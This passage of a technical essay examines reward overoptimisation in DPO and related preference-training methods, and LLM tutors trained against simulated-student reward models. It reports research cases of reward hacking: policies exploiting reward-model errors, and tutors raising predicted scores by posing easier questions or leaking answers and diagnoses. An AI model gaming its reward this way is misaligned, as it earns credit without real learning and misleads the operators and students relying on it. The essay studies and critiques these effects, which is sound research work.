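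The news app example shows how an experiment with a gold model can miss overoptimisation. Suppose again that readers open C more than anything else. A gold model built from millions of records of openings would then score A, B and C at 1, 2 and 2.5, and a well-trained proxy would learn the same scores. As the KL weight falls from 1 to 0.1, the policy's gold score rises with its proxy score, so the experiment finds no overoptimisation, even though the true value collapses as it did in the earlier table.

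Both the measurement and the remedies fail here. A larger reward model would bring $P$ closer to $G$ but leave $G-V$ unchanged. BSPO would treat C as well supported. C's advantage would be positive and hard to flip, so SignCert-PO would reinforce it.

These experiments leave out delayed effects for a similar reason. A policy receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets one score, so it can't gain or lose reward by changing the people it serves. A gold model could include such effects only if it were trained on records of them.

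An operator could still use this design on logged data. The news app's operator, for example, might fit a large reward model to the whole log, treat it as the gold reward, train proxies on a tenth of the records, and measure how far each policy can be optimised before its proxy and gold scores diverge. This would give a rough idea of how much optimisation the sparse records of C can support, but it would not show whether openings are worth pursuing.

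## Training on fixed preference pairs

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the proxy reward model scored new answers throughout training. Decision policies are often trained with less compute, using DPO on preference pairs that the developer builds once, before training begins. The reward model isn't used after that, so the policy can't keep finding new ways to exploit it. Overoptimisation can still occur, because choosing pairs by score favours the reward model's mistakes and because the DPO loss barely constrains actions that appear in no pair.

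### The error in picking a winner

Each pair sets the top-scoring of $N$ candidates against the bottom-scoring one. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and each score equals the true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner is then just the candidate with the largest error, which on average is

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

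where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For two candidates there is a shortcut. The larger of two numbers is their mean plus half the gap between them, and the average gap between two such errors is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the winner's score is too high by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. By symmetry, the loser's score is too low by the same amount.

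| Candidates | Winner's score too high by | Apparent gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.13σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 2.85σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 5.02σ |

If $\sigma$ is one point and all eight alerts are equally good, the chosen alert in the pair still scores 2.85 points higher than the rejected one. Under Bradley–Terry, an alert that was really 2.85 points better would win about 95 per cent of comparisons, but this pair contains no information about quality. Scoring the candidates again would not help, because the fitted reward model would make the same errors each time.

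Real candidates differ in quality, so their pairs are more useful than pairs of equally good candidates. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for normal noise, half of the winner's lead reflects a true difference in quality if true values vary as much as the errors do.

Errors also tend to be largest for actions that are rare in the log. If one of the eight equally good candidates has an error three times as variable as the others', it gets the top score about a third of the time and the bottom score about another third. If all the errors were equally variable, it would get each one time in eight. The action with the least reliable score therefore ends up in most of the pairs, with a label that is close to random.

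### Fixed, refreshed and online pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the candidates during training gave a large advantage. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) ran a similar comparison, with the company's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model as the true judge. They started from fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the fixed datasets, they sampled several responses to each of 120,000 user prompts, marked the highest-scoring one as chosen and picked the rejected one at random.

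Their training method penalises the difference between the policy's implicit reward margin for a pair and a target margin from an explicit reward model. DPO is the special case in which the target margin is infinite. The table shows how often the judge preferred the 70-billion-parameter policy to its starting point after training with a version of the method that uses finite targets. Each cell gives the win rate on held-out user prompts, then on AlpacaEval, a separate set of prompts.

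| Round | Pairs fixed within each round | Pairs generated online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 / 79.3 | 85.7 / 85.5 |
| 2 | 85.2 / 88.1 | 88.3 / 88.0 |
| 3 | 90.3 / 92.2 | 90.1 / 93.8 |

Online generation was clearly better in a single round, but rebuilding the pairs twice removed most of the difference. This improvement can't be attributed entirely to refreshing the responses, because the later rounds also introduced new prompts. Each round also used the latest policy as its reference, so the policy could move much further in three rounds than in one.

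Theory suggests some benefit from fresh responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case limit on how quickly any method can learn from pairs collected in advance. The limit depends on coverage, which is how likely the policy that supplied the responses was to produce those the best policy would give. As a policy improves, its own samples cover good responses better.

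All these gains came from using a judge whose preferences were correct by definition. When Sun and colleagues instead trained a reward model on the preference data and used it for online training, the 70-billion-parameter policy beat the initial policy only 52.9 per cent of the time on user prompts and 52.2 per cent on AlpacaEval. The learned reward kept rising during training while the judge's score fell. DPO on fixed pairs labelled by the judge reached win rates of 81.7 and 82.2 per cent, respectively.

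The comparison doesn't show that fixed pairs are safer, because the source of the labels also differed: the judge labelled the fixed pairs, and the learned model labelled the online ones. The study has no run on fixed pairs labelled by a learned reward model, which is what the news app would have to use. Sun and colleagues argue that rebuilding pairs only a few times makes reward hacking much less likely than fully online training does. That is plausible, because the policy gets fewer chances to find the reward model's errors, but their experiments don't test it.

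### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A policy can overoptimise even when its preference pairs are reliably labelled. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They first fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on about 92,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset.

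The study compared three losses, all functions of the implicit reward margin $m$, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO uses $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin widens. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $(m-1)^2$, which rises again if the margin goes past 1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses $\max(0,1-m)$, which stays at zero once the margin reaches 1. Each loss was tested at three model sizes and seven values of $\beta$, giving 63 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo judged each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset, with each pair shown in random order.

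For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference policy, peaked and then fell. Policies with a small $\beta$, which could move furthest from the reference, mostly did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. This was about 180 training steps, the first 150 of which were learning-rate warm-up. After that, the win rate dropped while the divergence kept growing. The team evaluated only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, so the true peak may be somewhat earlier or later.

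DPO and SLiC behaved much alike, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy at a given $\beta$ and overoptimised less. DPO's incentive to keep widening margins can't be the whole explanation for the decline, because SLiC declined similarly with no incentive to widen a margin beyond 1.

Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost at once, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that policy size made little difference under reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a DPO policy is its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies helped in Gao's experiments.

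The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well. Gao's best-of-n formula has that second form, so the data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but not which of Gao's formulas describes this better. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single small dip is unreliable. The stronger evidence is the pattern across many runs, along with similar curves for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

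Operators would want to find this peak without a judge, but the usual training statistics did not help. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had almost no relation to the loss or to the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and the win rate. The probability of the chosen summaries did not mark the peak either, because it began to fall while the win rate was still improving.

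DPO policies tend to write longer and longer answers because labellers often prefer length. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss to correct for this, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised, perhaps more than without it.

### What the loss leaves open

DPO can overoptimise without a separate reward model because its loss contains only the difference between the two halves of each pair. Suppose the pairs at the news app all compare alerts A and B, and none includes the alarmist C. The reference policy picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Here are two policies that DPO might produce:

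| Policy | A | B | C | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.200 | 0.790 | 0.010 | 1.78 |
| Q | 0.020 | 0.079 | 0.901 | 0.18 |

Both policies make B 3.95 times as likely as A, so they have the same DPO loss for every value of $\beta$. Q sends C to nine readers in ten, but this doesn't affect the loss.

The original objective's explicit KL penalty does not rule out Q under DPO, because DPO absorbs that penalty into the implicit reward. Q is the best policy under the original objective if the reward for C exceeds the reward for B by $6.1\beta$, and no pair contradicts such a reward. A separate reward model would at least score C based on similar alerts, whereas under DPO, C's implicit reward is whatever the trained policy implies.

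Rafailov and colleagues generalise this argument. Their smallest example has three answers and two contradictory labels, one for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for $y_2$ over $y_1$. Splitting the probability evenly between those two answers minimises the loss, but so does moving almost all of it to $y_3$, which appears in neither label. Datasets for language models cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, which allows a great many solutions like this.

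Training may not find such solutions, even though they exist. To test whether it does, the team built a small tree of choices, fine-tuned a recurrent network on three paths through the tree, and then trained it on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability moved to a few paths outside the pair. The amounts varied a good deal between runs, as expected if the loss does not determine where the probability goes.

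Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show how shared words can cause the shift. They analyse a policy that ignores word order and draws each word independently. For example, such a policy might write four-word headlines from a vocabulary of five words, all equally likely at first, and be trained on a single pair in which "storm closes coast road" is preferred to "storm closes main road". The loss depends only on "coast" and "main", so training raises the score of "coast" and lowers the score of "main" by the same amount.

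Once each score has moved by 3, the probability of the chosen headline has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.00007, because "storm", "closes" and "road" have all become less likely as "coast" has become more likely. The headline "coast coast coast coast" now has a probability of 0.57. The DPO loss has improved throughout. Real language models use context and don't collapse this easily, but they also share parameters between answers, so a change to one pair affects texts the developer never compared.

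Fisch and colleagues also prove that, when every answer appears in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the DPO loss approaches its minimum for any policy that gives rejected answers no probability and chosen ones at least a little. Nearly all the probability may go to answers that appear in no pair. In this setting, $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches the minimum, but not where it ends up. How far probability can drift to unseen answers depends on the task. The pairs can include every option for a policy that chooses among five dose levels, but only a small fraction of the possible answers for a tutor that writes free text.

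### Copying the reward model's margins

One remedy keeps the fixed dataset but replaces the labels with scores. Fisch and colleagues call it reward-model distillation. They train an explicit reward model $r$ and then fit the policy's implicit margin $m$ to the reward model's margin on each pair, by minimising

$$\Big(m-\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The policy therefore learns how much higher one response in each pair scores than the other, which DPO's labels don't record. The new loss has a finite target for every pair. It also needs no human labels, so the developer can score as many pairs as computing time allows.

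The team tested distillation on summaries in which length was a misleading signal. They relabelled the TL;DR data with an "oracle" reward model that stood in for human judgement, then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the set. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher, so training sets that favoured short ones were the harder test. When the longer summary won half the time or less, distillation earned a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO. When it won more than 60 per cent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

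On an ordinary helpfulness dataset, distillation did only slightly better than DPO. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, distillation from one reward model beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.6 per cent of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues tested the same squared loss on fixed pairs and found it worse than DPO. It scored 63.3 per cent against DPO's 70.5 with the smaller model, and 72.1 against 81.7 with the larger. A version that matched win probabilities instead of raw margins did about as well as DPO. Distillation therefore seems most useful when the preference data have a bias that the developer's test conditions don't share.

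Distillation does not protect against errors in the reward model. Fisch and colleagues prove that when the pairs cover every possible answer, distillation gives exactly the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. In the news app example, this gives the policies in the original table, including the one that sends C to most readers.

### Pessimism about poorly covered answers

Pessimistic methods allow for errors in the reward model by preferring actions that look good under every plausible reward. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a case in which staying close to the reference policy doesn't give the same protection. The initial model picks each of three options equally often. The data contain many comparisons involving the best option but only one involving a bad option, which the bad option wins by chance. DPO then shifts probability towards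 the bad option without having to move far from the initial model.

They prove that in cases like this DPO, IPO and a related method called SimPO can lose more than 0.15 of expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10 per cent. For DPO this holds at every value of $\beta$. Training can also make a strong initial model worse through the opposite mistake, when a good option appears in few comparisons and loses by chance.

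Their remedy, POWER-DL, maximises a robust version of the reward that favours well-covered options, and adjusts the labels of untrustworthy pairs during training so that those pairs gradually stop influencing the policy. They compared POWER-DL with DPO in several set-ups, using two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The largest lead they report for POWER-DL is 13.0 points on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, and 11.5 on the other, Arena-Hard.

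Fisch and colleagues state the pessimistic goal as a contest. Given a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models, the policy should do well even under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ must contain a good reward model for the guarantee to mean much, but if it contains too many models, at least one will penalise any given change to the policy, and the policy will hardly move.

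In practice, the team adds a penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to the training loss. This reverses the usual order of the two policies, so the penalty averages over the reference policy's answers and grows quickly when the new policy becomes much less likely to give them. The penalty is 0.38 for P and 2.62 for Q, so it distinguishes the two policies that DPO could not.

In the summary experiment, adding this penalty to plain DPO did no better than the distillation methods. Combining it with distillation from five reward models did well, and was generally the best approach when the training data favoured short summaries. But the team had deliberately trained the five models on data with different length biases, so they had to know which bias to worry about. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model did not help.

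Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, build the ensemble from policies instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts and trains a policy on each, using a slightly more cautious form of the DPO loss. An answer's final probability depends on the policy that likes it least:

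$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\tilde\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)},$$

where $\zeta^\ell$ puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. Suppose one policy at the news app, trained on the pairs that make C look good, picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, while another has 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. If their corrections are equal, the minima are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.16, 0.81 and 0.03. C gets little weight because only one policy favours it.

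Such minima can't be summed over all possible texts, so PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. This takes longer when they disagree. For finite sets of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO is competitive with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy it searches over. Unlike earlier methods with similar guarantees, PEPO can be used without knowing how the answers in the dataset were produced, which suits logs from human editors. Barla and colleagues also report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion.

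However, PEPO's protection depends on the parts of the data having independent errors. In the pipeline for decision policies, one reward model usually labels every pair. If it overrates C, every part of the dataset contains the same mistake, and all $L$ policies will agree on it. The news app would have to split the original log, fit a separate reward model to each part and use each one to label its own pairs. With only ten records of C, most of those reward models would have almost no data on it, so they would probably disagree about C, as the method requires, but they would all still predict openings instead of subscriptions.

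### Does caution backfire later?

Some operators train on fixed data first and continue online after launch. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026), a workshop paper, reports that a more cautious first stage can make the online stage less safe. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, with DPO on general chat preferences at three values of $\beta$. They then continued training each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy. The true reward was the share of problems with the correct final answer.

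The Goodhart gap here is the difference between the proxy reward and the accuracy after each is divided by its starting value. The measure of damage is the area under this gap over the whole run, counting only the times when the scaled proxy reward was higher than the scaled accuracy.

| DPO β | Damage measure | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
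| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

By this measure, the most conservative version degraded almost five times as much as the least conservative. The proposed explanation is that a large $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied, which leads the policy into regions where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

The design can't support that conclusion. The KL penalty in the online stage also scales with $\beta$, so the three versions differed in both stages. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of cautious offline training. The paper gives one result per setting. Three results in random order would be increasing one time in six, yet the paper reports the ordering as statistically significant. It also fits a three-parameter curve to these three points and uses it to recommend a maximum $\beta$ of 1.08. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the curve fits exactly by construction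 and that they tested only one model family.

The damage measure also has a problem. The gap was negative for most of the training, meaning accuracy had grown more than the proxy, each relative to its starting value. For the smallest $\beta$, the gap fell as low as −3 million. The formula gives a number of that size if measured accuracy started at zero and later reached roughly a third, because it then divides by a tiny constant included to prevent division by zero. If that happened, the extreme value reflects a policy that was getting better at mathematics, and the areas for the three versions are not comparable.

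The measurements also do not match the explanation. The entropy of the three policies' answers, a measure of their variety, was almost identical after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative version's answers were closest to the reward models' training data rather than furthest from it. The paper also claims to prove that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result.

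A better test would give every version the same online penalty, repeat each run several times and report proxy reward and accuracy separately. It would also need to include a method such as PEPO, because "conservative" in this experiment means a large $\beta$, which keeps a policy near its reference. Rashidinejad and Tian had already shown that such a policy can still favour an option that the data barely cover.

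## Tutors trained on a model of student answers

A tutor succeeds if the student can later solve similar problems alone, but the tutor can see much sooner whether the student's next answer is right. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used DPO on fixed preference pairs to train a language model to make remarks that are likely to lead to a correct next answer. This decision policy chooses the tutor's next remark based on the dialogue so far.

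### The student model

The logged data came from MathDial, a public dataset of about 2,800 dialogues on school maths problems. Each dialogue starts from a wrong solution, and the tutor tries to lead the student to the right one. Crowd workers played the tutors and are therefore the behaviour policy. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, played the students, so the data contain no answers from real students.

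The reward model for student answers, called LLMKT, comes from earlier work by Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*. Knowledge tracing means estimating from past answers which skills a student has mastered. GPT-4o labelled each student answer as correct or incorrect and listed the skills that the tutor's question required. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read the dialogue up to the tutor's latest remark and output a probability of mastery $\hat z_k$ for each of the $K$ skills. The predicted chance of a correct answer is the average, and training minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome $y$:

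$$\hat y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat z_k, \qquad -\big[y\log\hat y+(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\big].$$

On held-out MathDial dialogues, LLMKT had an AUC of 0.77 and was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common label. The researchers also trained and tested it on 153 dialogues between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's GPT-4-based tutor. There its AUC was 0.66 and its accuracy was 58.0 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for guessing. This result gives little reason to trust the method with real students, though the drop may be due to the far smaller dataset rather than to real students being harder to predict.

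LLMKT may be worse at comparing tutor remarks than even its AUC of 0.77 suggests. The AUC pools answers from all dialogues, whereas creating training pairs requires comparing several remarks to the same student. Suppose half of all students answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent of the time, whatever the tutor writes. A model given only each student's group would have an AUC of 0.75 but would be useless for choosing a remark. LLMKT improves on this imaginary model by using the wording of the tutor's question. Methods that used only skills and past correctness reached at most 0.64 on MathDial. But neither paper reports how accurately LLMKT ranks different remarks in the same situation.

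### From two scores to a tutor

The second part of the reward is a teaching rubric, which GPT-4o applied to each candidate remark. It has six yes-or-no items: whether the remark is accurate, helps the student progress, identifies the error, gives a useful hint, withholds the final answer and encourages the student. GPT-4o also gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, which the team rescaled to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The combined score is

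$$s = \lambda\,\hat y + (1-\lambda)\,r,$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ in the main experiment.

The candidates came from four sources: the human tutor's original remark, GPT-4o prompted with the rubric and the goal of a correct answer, and two smaller Llama models with a generic prompt. The team formed a training pair whenever two scores differed by more than 0.1, rather than keeping only the best and worst candidates. This gave 9,662 pairs.

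The reference policy was Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on GPT-4o's remarks. For the DPO stage, the team set $\beta$ to 0.1, which they describe as low. They found that LLMKT's predictions rose only when a low $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference.

The table shows results for 3,101 tutor turns in 588 test dialogues. The first column of figures is LLMKT's average predicted chance of a correct next answer. The next four each show the share of turns that met one rubric item, and the last is the overall mark.

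| Tutor | Predicted correct | Accurate | Progress | Hint | Withholds answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 9.40 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 7.20 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on human remarks | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 4.73 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on GPT-4o remarks | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 8.93 |
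| Llama, after DPO | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 9.37 |

DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct answer to 0.65, a third higher than GPT-4o's 0.49, with almost the same rubric mark. The human tutors' low marks are weak evidence of how well they taught, because they were not working to this rubric and often just asked the student to try again. Their remarks are also the only ones in the table that received replies, while the other rows show predicted replies to remarks that no student, real or simulated, received.

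In a smaller test on 500 turns, the team varied $\lambda$, the weight on LLMKT, from 0 to 1. Higher values generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the rubric mark. Going from 0.75 to 1, which removed the rubric's remaining weight, did not raise predicted correctness any further.

### Easier questions and leaked answers

A tutor can make a correct reply more likely by explaining the idea better, but also by asking an easier question or giving away the answer. LLMKT predicts the student's reply to whatever the tutor asks, so the policy chooses the questions on which its own reward depends.

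In one test dialogue, the problem is about Chloe, who buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student forgot to subtract what she paid. The human tutor pointed out the missing cost and asked for another try, and LLMKT predicted a 0.33 chance that the student would then answer correctly. GPT-4o's reply worked out the profit on half a dozen and left the student to find the total, and the predicted chance was 0.59. The DPO tutor's question was what $50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted chance was 0.84.

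Good teachers break problems into steps, and asking for the cost of half a dozen is a sensible first step. But a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised LLMKT's predictions mainly by posing concrete, more manageable tasks. Most of these tasks were harder than dividing 50 by 2, though some needed only simple arithmetic. The rise to 0.65 could therefore come as much from easier questions as from better explanations.

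The rubric only partly protects against tutors giving away the answer. Suppose that stating the answer would raise the predicted chance of a correct reply from 0.50 to 0.95. With equal weights, the overall mark would have to fall by more than four points out of ten to cancel the gain. It might not fall that far, because withholding the answer is only one of six items and GPT-4o decides how much it matters. GPT-4o judged that the DPO tutor withheld the final answer 99 per cent of the time, but the rubric can miss partial giveaways. GPT-4o's own strawberry remark received full marks, although Scarlatos and colleagues criticise it for supplying half of the solution.

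Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, show what can happen without such protection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor by reinforcement learning on whole conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B playing the student. The reward was the share of the student's answers after the conversation that were correct, minus a penalty if language-model judges found that the tutor had leaked the solution or taught badly. They evaluated the tutor with a different leakage judge and a reward model for teaching quality that was not used in training.

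| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations leaking the solution (%) | Separate teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
| Trained, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Without a penalty, the solve rate rose while the teaching score fell well below its starting value. This is overoptimisation to the extent that the separate model measures good teaching. With a penalty of 0.5, the solve rate kept most of its gain and leaks fell below their original level. However, the simulated student answered the same problem with the conversation still in its input, which is closer to an open-book test than a test of learning. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports the same shortcut in clinical teaching. When the reward emphasised whether a group of students reached the right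 diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early.

A stricter design makes good conduct a condition for reward instead of one term in an average. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards the tutor only if a language model checking the transcript finds that everything the tutor stated is correct and that it did not leak the answer, so a larger gain in the student's score can't make up for a leak the model catches. The reward is the student's improvement from a pre-test to a post-test, divided by the largest improvement possible. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 therefore counts as 0.5.

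Even an unaided correct answer may not reflect lasting learning. *MC-CPO* (2026) counted correct answers after which a learning platform recorded no increase in mastery. They made up 26.5 per cent of 340,988 interactions on Junyi Academy and 3.1 per cent of interactions in a second dataset. The paper treats these as reward hacking in deployed systems, which seems too strong. A platform may require several correct answers before it records mastery, and a student who has already mastered a skill has no increase left to record.

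### The same model chooses and grades

LLMKT helped choose the training pairs and then reported the improvement. Write $q$ for the true chance of a correct next answer and $e$ for LLMKT's error, so that $\hat y = q+e$. The reported gain is then

$$\Delta \hat y = \Delta q + \Delta e.$$

Training favours remarks with a high $\hat y$, whether the high value comes from $q$ or $e$. If LLMKT is also used to grade the trained tutor, nobody can tell how much of the 16-point lead over GPT-4o is real.

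If LLMKT overrates any remark that ends in a short arithmetic question, it will also do so in the test dialogues, so the problem remains even though those dialogues were new to the tutor. The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven, because GPT-4o was prompted to elicit a correct answer but only the DPO tutor was trained on LLMKT's scores.

The rubric results are circular in the same way. GPT-4o scored the training candidates, wrote the remarks that the reference policy imitated, and graded the final tutors, including itself.

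In the study's one check that uses neither model, two university students compared remarks from the human tutor, GPT-4o and the DPO tutor at 50 points in 10 dialogues. They saw the remarks in random order and ranked them from 1, the most likely to draw a correct answer. The DPO tutor's average rank was 1.75, against 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also had the highest average rubric mark, at 8.55, against 7.36 for the human tutors and 8.07 for GPT-4o. Scarlatos and colleagues report that all these differences are statistically significant.

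However, the two annotators barely agreed about the rankings. Their Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06. Ignoring ties, they put two remarks in the same order about 53 per cent of the time. Their agreement with LLMKT was similar, at 0.08. The averages favour the DPO tutor, but they come from only 10 dialogues. The annotators, like LLMKT, were predicting the student's next answer, and nobody measured whether students learned anything.

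### What an independent check would need

An easy first step would be to have GPT-3.5, which played the students in MathDial, answer the new tutor's remarks. Another would be to grade the remarks with a second student model, built on a different base model and trained on different dialogues. Either check could reveal errors specific to LLMKT, but not errors that all the models share.

A convincing check would require researchers to assign real students at random to the DPO tutor or a comparison tutor such as GPT-4o, and give everyone the same test before and after. The test should use new problems that need the same skills, with no tutor or transcript to consult, so that neither easier questions nor leaked answers could raise the score. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasted. If each student answered a single test question, detecting a rise from 50 to 55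 per cent correct with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 1,600 students per group, though longer tests would reduce this number. Scarlatos and colleagues also call for trials with real students and for training on longer-term outcomes.

### How closely simulated students match real ones

Some of the same researchers later tested simulated students directly in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They used about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a maths platform. At each turn, a model read the real dialogue so far and wrote the student's next message. The table shows how often the model's message matched the real one in type (such as an answer or a request for help), in correctness and, where the real student made a mistake, in the mistake itself.

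| Simulated student | Same kind of message (%) | Same correctness (%) | Same mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0 | 59.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 57.6 | 58.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real students | 66.7 | 56.7 | 6.6 |
| The same model after DPO | 68.4 | 57.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real student's behaviour | 51.0 | 67.6 | 18.7 |

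Fine-tuning on real students made the messages more realistic, but no model reproduced mistakes well. Even GPT-4.1, given a summary of what the student was about to do, matched fewer than one in five mistakes. Prompted models also gave too many correct answers, which helps explain why their correctness scores look fairly good. A perfect simulator would score below 100 per cent because real students are partly unpredictable, and the highest achievable score is unknown. Still, correcting mistakes is the whole purpose of a MathDial conversation. MathDial's students were also simulated, by prompting an older model. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues recommend A/B tests with real students before tutors trained this way are widely used.

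Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, had more success by fine-tuning a small model on many learners' records and then on each individual's. The simulators of 30 chess players predicted their moves 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 prompted with the player's history. The lead was much smaller in maths, where the task was to predict which of four options a student chose (63.8 per cent to 61.2 per cent).

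Their simulators also reached the right answer after reading a tutor's guidance 91 per cent of the time in chess and 92 per cent in maths, well ahead of GPT-5.4. But a simulated student who always understood the tutor would score 100 per cent, so this score doesn't measure realism. Language models wrote the guidance afterwards for both subjects, so there was no record of how the real learners would have responded to it.

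Yang and colleagues then trained chess tutors by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how much a simulated student's move improved after the tutor's explanation. Eight competitive players rated the explanations without knowing which tutor had written them, giving 74 annotations in all.

| Chess tutor | Free of misleading errors (%) | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
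| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Rewarded through GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6 | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Rewarded through StudentSim | 90.5 | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Here the evaluation is independent of the reward, and the choice of reward clearly mattered. But the better simulated student may not explain the difference, because the StudentSim reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. These closely match two of the three qualities the players rated. The small drop in accuracy with the GPT-5.4 reward amounts to about three explanations. The players judged explanations rather than learning, and Yang and colleagues leave retention and forgetting to future work.

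### Simulated users beyond tutoring

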